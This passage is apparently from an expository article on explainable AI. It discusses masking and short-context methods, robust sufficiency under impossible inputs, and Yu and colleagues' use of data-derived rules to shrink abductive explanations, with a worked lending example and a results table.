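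Text offers a more natural way to remove features. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) takes passages where a language model predicts the next token correctly and confidently, and finds the shortest stretch of text immediately before that token that still produces a correct, confident prediction. Language models are often given short texts, so a shortened context is much less unusual than one full of gaps. But the method can only cut from the beginning. If the prediction depends on one name from 500 words earlier, the result contains all 500 words.

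Large language models can also explain a classification by naming the words that matter for it. Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to test such explanations of film-review sentiment and again found encoding. In the constructed example "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a model could conclude from "not great" that the film was bad, but select "terrible" because it signals a bad review more clearly. The selected word predicts the right label, although it describes the day.

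### Whether proofs avoid the problem

Robust sufficiency needs no baseline and doesn't depend on the result for a single masked input. If a subset guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, it also guarantees the prediction for all realistic values. The out-of-distribution objection therefore doesn't affect the claim that an abductive explanation is sufficient for the prediction.

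Impossible inputs do affect the claim that every feature in a robustly sufficient subset is needed. The verifier may keep a feature because of a counterexample that could never occur, and the model's prediction on such an input can depend on the random seed, as it can for a masked image. The subset can then be too large, because a changed prediction on one impossible input is enough to keep a feature. Under baseline sufficiency, the subset can be too small, because the prediction only has to stay the same on one unrealistic input.

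A small perturbation radius ε makes strange counterexamples less likely, but the explanation then doesn't show what the model would do without the free features.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

For tables of data, one can instead exclude the impossible inputs. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues do this in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, with the same rules from the training data that made their check of Anchors and SHAP fairer. One such rule is "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". A set S is then sufficient if

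F(z) = F(x) for every z that satisfies the rules and has z_S = x_S.

Suppose nobody with a steady job has a recent default. The lender's applicant (1,1,1,0) needs 3 points. Without this rule, the worst filling for {1} is (1,0,0,1), which scores 1. The rule excludes that input, so the lowest possible score is 3. The abductive explanation {1} therefore replaces {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}, while {2,3,4} remains.

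Yu and colleagues prove that every abductive explanation computed without the rules contains one that is valid with them, so the smallest explanation can only shrink or stay the same. The smallest contrastive explanation can only grow or stay the same, because the rules exclude some of the changes that would alter the prediction. For example, changing a person's status to "married" may be enough to change a prediction of low income, but if the rules don't allow a married person to be listed as "not in family", both features have to change.

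They tested this on 62 versions of 24 public datasets, with rules of up to five conditions. Each dataset had almost 2,000 rules on average, and the rules were about 99% accurate on new data. The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for binarized neural networks, whose weights take only two values.

| Dataset | Features | Abductive, without rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
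|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 65 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Reoffending (compas) | 16 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Loans (lending) | 35 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Reoffending (recidivism) | 29 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

In some cases, the smallest abductive explanation for a network fell from 17 features to 2. But for boosted trees on the loan data, the average fell only from 2.0 to 1.8, because the explanations were already short. The rules also reduced the average time to compute an abductive explanation for the networks from 196 milliseconds to 152.

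A shorter explanation is easier to read but can reveal less about the model. Yu and colleagues give an example in which a model outputs yes if at least two of three features, a, b and c, are 1. The input is (1,1,0), and the rules for which inputs can occur require a and b to be 1 whenever c is 0. Under these rules, {c} is an abductive explanation, because c = 0 guarantees that a and b are 1 and therefore that the output is yes. The explanation is correct for every input that can occur, but it uses the only feature whose value counts against a yes in this model.

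Yu and colleagues' program provides a partial safeguard. After finding an explanation, it identifies a minimal set of rules that the explanation depends on, so a reader can see that c = 0 is enough only because of what it implies about a and b. The reader can also reject a rule that holds in the training data by coincidence. This works for tables with a few dozen columns, where each rule is a short sentence about people or loans. No comparable list of rules separates real photographs from the masked images that started the dispute.
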